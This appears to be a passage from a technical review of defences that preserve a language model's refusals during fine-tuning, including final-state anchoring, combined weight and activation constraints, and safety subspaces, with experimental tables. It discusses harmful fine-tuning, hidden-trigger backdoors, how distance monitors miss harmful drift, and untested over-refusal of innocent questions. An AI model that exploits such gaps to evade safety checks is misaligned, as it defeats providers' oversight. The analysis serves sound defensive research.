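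For a small shift $\delta$, the log-odds change by about $g \cdot \delta$, where $g$ is their gradient with respect to the activations. Depending on its direction, a shift of a given length can change them by anything from $-\lVert g\rVert\lVert\delta\rVert$ to $+\lVert g\rVert\lVert\delta\rVert$. A distance penalty may even remove the harmful part of the movement last, because training under the penalty favours shifts that lower the task loss most for their length. If the data teach harmful answers, shifts along the directions that control refusal are likely to be among these.

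### What the stress tests found

Lu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on harmful examples while penalising its distance from the reference model. One run measured that distance in activations and another in weights. With the activation penalty, the share of harmful answers rose from 12% to 59% between two checkpoints, though the activation distance was about 35 at both. With the weight penalty, the share rose from 8% to 73% while the weight distance fell from 0.90 to 0.88. Training on harmless film reviews moved the model further on both measures.

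These results show that distance alone is not a reliable measure of safety, since a provider watching either number would have seen nothing wrong between the two checkpoints. They are weaker evidence against activation penalties in general, because both constraints were penalties of one fixed strength rather than hard limits, and a stronger penalty might have held the model closer and kept it safer. The comparison with film reviews is also loose, because that run had no penalty.

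The activations may also have moved more than "barely". Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured the vectors at layer 20 of the chat version of the same model and found a median length of 14.9, so a distance of 35 would be more than twice the length of a typical vector there. Lu and colleagues describe their figure as an average over layers but don't explain how they combined the tokens. If it covers a text of 100 tokens, each with a vector of length 14.9, the combined length is 149 and the shift is about 23%. On that reading, the activations had already moved a fair distance by the first checkpoint, and the model then became much more harmful without its activations getting any farther from their starting point.

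The researchers also looked at whether harmful training depends on a few directions in weight space. They obtained eight weight updates that were almost at right angles to one another, and each raised the share of harmful answers above 65%. If a defence blocks a single known direction, harmful training can therefore still use many others.

### Anchoring the final state

The remedy Lu and colleagues propose, safety bottleneck regularisation, applies the usual activation penalty only to the last token's final hidden state and averages the penalty over a small set of harmful prompts. The model generates the first word of its reply from that hidden state alone. The reference vectors never change, so the provider can compute them once instead of running the reference model during training. With eight prompts, training took 7% longer.

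In the main experiment, a tenth of the training examples were harmful and the rest came from one of four ordinary tasks: classifying film reviews, sorting news stories, school mathematics and following general instructions. Training made 20 passes over up to 1,000 examples. The table shows averages across the four tasks. The task score combines accuracy on the first three with the win rate against another model's answers on the fourth.

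| Method | What it acts on | Harmful answers (%) | Task score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | – | 70.70 | 78.07 |
| Vaccine | Prepares the model in advance for shifts in its activations | 62.53 | 73.34 |
| Booster | Harmful gradient directions | 62.33 | 73.66 |
| Lisa | Distance between old and new weights | 52.45 | 73.50 |
| First-token constraint | Probabilities of the training tokens | 25.10 | 76.04 |
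| Final-state anchor | Final hidden state on eight harmful prompts | 5.68 | 78.17 |

The anchor removed most of the harm without measurably reducing task performance. On film reviews, the rate of harmful answers stayed between 4% and 8% as the harmful share of the data rose from 5% to 30%. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 1.1 7B gave similar results, with a worst case of 10.3%. When the harmful behaviour depended on a hidden trigger in the prompt, the anchor cut the rate of harmful answers to triggered prompts from 65.7% to 4.7%.

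A single anchor prompt worked nearly as well as eight, reducing harmful answers on the film-review task from 67.8% to about 6%. To explain this, Lu and colleagues measured how far other prompts were from one anchor, a question about making a bomb. The mean squared distance was about 2.5 for unseen harmful requests and 6.8 for harmless prompts. If the model represents most harmful requests almost identically just before it refuses, anchoring the representation of one may also keep the others from shifting.

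But the harmless prompts were film reviews, which differ from the anchor in format and subject as well as in harmfulness. An innocent question that sounds alarming, like those in XSTest, might lie much closer to the anchor. The evaluation doesn't test for over-refusal, so the anchor could be making the model refuse some of these questions without this being detected. The anchor prompts also resemble the test prompts, because both are direct harmful questions of the kind found in the public data set BeaverTails.

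Another gap is that the loss fixes only the vector behind the first word of the reply. This is often enough, because a model that has begun to refuse tends to continue, but it may not be if an attacker supplies the opening words. Lu and colleagues say their method doesn't directly address jailbreaks used after training, and they didn't test this attack.

### Is the final state just another output?

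Token scores are linear in the final hidden state, and the output matrix is frozen here, so if that state exactly matches the original model's, every next-token probability does too. Safety bottleneck regularisation is therefore close to a constraint on outputs, and its success is poor evidence that anchoring a model's internal representations works.

The first-token constraint in the table, from Qi and colleagues, acts on output probabilities and left 25.10% of answers harmful. It differs from the final-state anchor in more than where it acts, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of that choice. The first-token constraint has no anchor prompts and only slows learning on the customer's training text, so the model has plenty of time to change over 20 passes. The final-state anchor pulls the model back at every step, using prompts the provider chose.

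The comparison therefore varies both what is constrained (states or probabilities) and which text is used (separate harmful prompts or the training text). A KL penalty on the first token of the reply, computed on the same eight prompts, would separate the two effects, but Lu and colleagues don't report one.

Anchoring the hidden state could still work better in that test, because the squared distance increases with shifts that barely change the KL. With only one or a few anchor prompts, this extra detail might help the constraint generalise to requests the provider never listed. This is a reasonable guess about why one prompt was enough, but a KL penalty might generalise just as well.

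### Middle layer or last layer?

Lu and colleagues also tried anchoring other layers, using the film-review task. With the anchor at layer 2, 76.8% of answers were harmful, more than with plain training. The share of harmful answers fell slowly with depth to 55.9% at layer 30, then dropped to 5.8% at the final layer, 32. BLOCK-EM had shown the reverse in a model with the same architecture, where blocking features worked at layer 20 but was much weaker at layer 32.

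Lu and colleagues attribute their result to the layers above the anchor, which can rebuild a harmful answer from a harmless-looking state. That is probably right, but two layers seem few for so much rebuilding, and the harmful signal could also arrive through attention. If they anchored only the last token at every depth, as their main method does, the vectors for the rest of the prompt were free to change, and layers 31 and 32 could draw the harmful signal from them. No attention follows the last layer, so a vector anchored there determines the next word by itself. BLOCK-EM is less exposed to this problem because it constrains every token of the answer.

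The kind of harm also matters. Refusals depend mostly on a reply's first few words, so anchoring the model's internal state just before those words can preserve refusals. This would do little against emergent misalignment, where a harmful answer may start the same way as a good one.

An experiment by Ustaomeroglu and Qu supports this explanation. They took a model whose misalignment had returned during long training and replaced its vectors for the prompt, but not the answer, with the original model's, one layer at a time. Replacing them at early layers reduced misalignment more than at layer 20 or later. The last layer, where the intervention is closest to the final-state anchor, was in the group that helped least. The researchers call this evidence weak, but it fits their success in patching the answer's own tokens at layer 20.

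Two other differences could matter:

- **Anchor data.** Lu and colleagues use separate harmful prompts, so they can hold the final state tightly without opposing the customer's task. BLOCK-EM computes its penalty on the training text. Near the output, the activations on that text largely encode the words that the model is supposed to learn, so a strict penalty there would conflict with the task.
- **Directions.** Lu and colleagues match the whole vector, whereas BLOCK-EM restricts 20 features. At the last layer, 20 features leave many other ways of producing the same words. In a middle layer they may correspond to something more general, such as a persona, that affects many answers at once.

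BLOCK-EM's weak result at the last layer may also be partly due to its mismatched autoencoder. Lu and colleagues trained for more updates too, about 625 compared with 92 in the main BLOCK-EM runs, although BLOCK-EM used a higher learning rate.

The two results are therefore compatible, and neither identifies a single best layer for every purpose. The evidence favours anchoring the final state on harmful prompts to preserve refusals, and a middle layer across the whole answer to limit emergent misalignment. Applying both methods to both problems would test this directly. Freezing the layers above each middle-layer anchor would also help, since this improved BLOCK-EM and Lu and colleagues didn't try it.

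### Constraining weights and activations together

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that constraining either weights or activations alone can't preserve safety. They consider a layer with weight matrix $W_0$ and input $h_0$. If fine-tuning changes these by $\Delta W$ and $\Delta h$, the layer's output before its activation function changes by approximately

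$$W_0\,\Delta h + \Delta W\,h_0$$

Keeping $\Delta W$ small does not limit the first term, which comes from the change in input, and keeping $\Delta h$ small does not limit the second, which comes from the change in weights. For example, a layer with a single weight of 2 and an input of 3 outputs 6. Changing only the input to 4 raises the output to 8, and changing only the weight to 3 raises it to 9.

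This correctly describes one layer, but it doesn't prove that a whole model needs both constraints. For a fixed prompt, a layer's input can change only if the weights of earlier layers have changed, so $\Delta h$ would be zero throughout if every weight stayed the same. Similarly, if the activations at every layer matched on a prompt, the answer to that prompt would match too. In practice, however, each constraint covers only some of the weights or some prompts, so using both may prevent changes that one alone would miss.

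Peng and colleagues combine two existing kinds of constraint, one on weights and one on activations. The weight constraint projects each update to one matrix in the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers, so that the matrix's outputs on stored harmful prompts stay almost unchanged. NSPO uses the same algebra, but its stored data come from general tasks. The activation constraint penalises changes in 100 sparse-autoencoder features on harmful prompts. Training the autoencoder takes 6.5 hours on one GPU, and each later fine-tuning run takes less than 10% longer.

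After full fine-tuning on ordinary data for three tasks, the combined method reduced the average share of harmful answers from 52.5% to 10.8% in Llama 2 7B, 66.0% to 9.8% in Llama 3 8B, 64.5% to 24.2% in Mistral 7B and 42.2% to 10.1% in Gemma 2 9B. Average task accuracy stayed within a point of plain training. The next table comes from a separate set of runs that tested each constraint alone. All the figures here are recalculated from the underlying scores because two of the published averages don't match them.

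| Average harmful answers (%) | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 50.2 | 52.2 | 64.8 | 48.7 |
| Weights only | 14.5 | 17.1 | 19.2 | 17.0 |
| Activations only | 19.6 | 19.7 | 31.9 | 20.0 |
| Both | 12.8 | 10.9 | 23.8 | 10.1 |

Either constraint alone removes at least half of the harm, and the weight constraint works better in all four models. Adding the activation penalty to it helps by about two points in Llama 2 and six or seven in Llama 3 and Gemma, but in Mistral the weight constraint works better alone. These differences are smaller than some of the unexplained variation between runs. Plain training of Llama 3 on what appear to be the same three tasks gave 66.0% in the first experiment and 52.2% in the second. Llama 3's accuracy on school mathematics is also odd. It was 62% with the weight constraint, 61% with the activation penalty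 and 72% with both, and there is no obvious reason why adding a second constraint should help a model learn.

Protection also weakened under harder conditions. When half of the film-review training data were harmful, Llama 2 gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time with both constraints, compared with 82.0% under plain training. At a learning rate five times the default, it gave harmful answers 68% of the time with both constraints.

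Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) note as a limitation in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* that the baselines were all other ways of constraining or adjusting fine-tuning. The baselines didn't include a KL penalty or the final-state anchor. The anchor's results count against the general claim, because the anchor constrains activations alone and kept harmful answers to about 6% even with harmful examples in the data. The models and training settings differ too much to rank the two methods. Coupling looks useful when each constraint is loose, but the evidence doesn't show that it is necessary.

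### Does safety have a subspace of its own?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for a set of directions specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models and didn't find one. Some defences rely on such a set existing, so that a provider can protect it and leave the other directions free to change.

They first extracted the strongest directions of the weight change that had turned each base model into a chat model. They then fine-tuned the chat models on mathematics or on harmful examples, and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. Keeping these directions preserved more of the update's effect than keeping random ones, for both harmful and mathematics training. When they mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data and removed the same directions from the update, harmfulness and mathematical skill fell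 together. Any change along these directions seems to have a large effect.

In Llama 2 7B, however, harmfulness was more concentrated in the top directions than mathematical skill was. The top half of the directions preserved 52% of the increase in harmfulness, compared with 21–25% for random directions. For mathematics, the figures were 60% and 50%, though the scores are too coarse for a precise comparison.

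In the other two experiments, Ponkshe and colleagues measured how much the main subspaces of two weight updates, or of two sets of activations, overlap. The score is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if every direction in one is at right angles to every direction in the other. Weight updates from harmful training overlapped more with those from mathematics training than with those from the original alignment. Activations from two sets of harmful prompts didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with activations from mathematics problems.

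This makes a cleanly separate safety subspace unlikely, but a model could still represent harmful and harmless requests differently. Suppose harmful requests lie near $+3$ on a line and harmless ones near $-3$. Both groups span the same line, so their overlap is 1, but a single threshold separates them perfectly. A refusal direction could work this way. It could also account for too little of the total variation to appear among the main directions.

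Ponkshe and colleagues accept that steering along one direction can control refusals in a given model, but they dispute the stronger claim that this direction is specific to safety and keeps its role as training continues. They limit their conclusion to linear subspaces. Peng and colleagues cite the work as a reason to constrain activations as well as weights, while Seth and colleagues call the low-rank account of safety "contested" and offer software for testing repairs that rely on it.

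The finding is most damaging to methods such as SafeLoRA, which treat the difference between a base model and its chat version as representing safety. It matters less for constraints defined by a model's behavior on particular prompts. The final-state anchor and the weight projection of Peng and colleagues both limit changes in the model's responses to harmful requests, and neither requires those responses to use directions that nothing else uses. If safety and ordinary skills share directions, such constraints could still interfere with learning, although the task scores in both studies show little sign of this.
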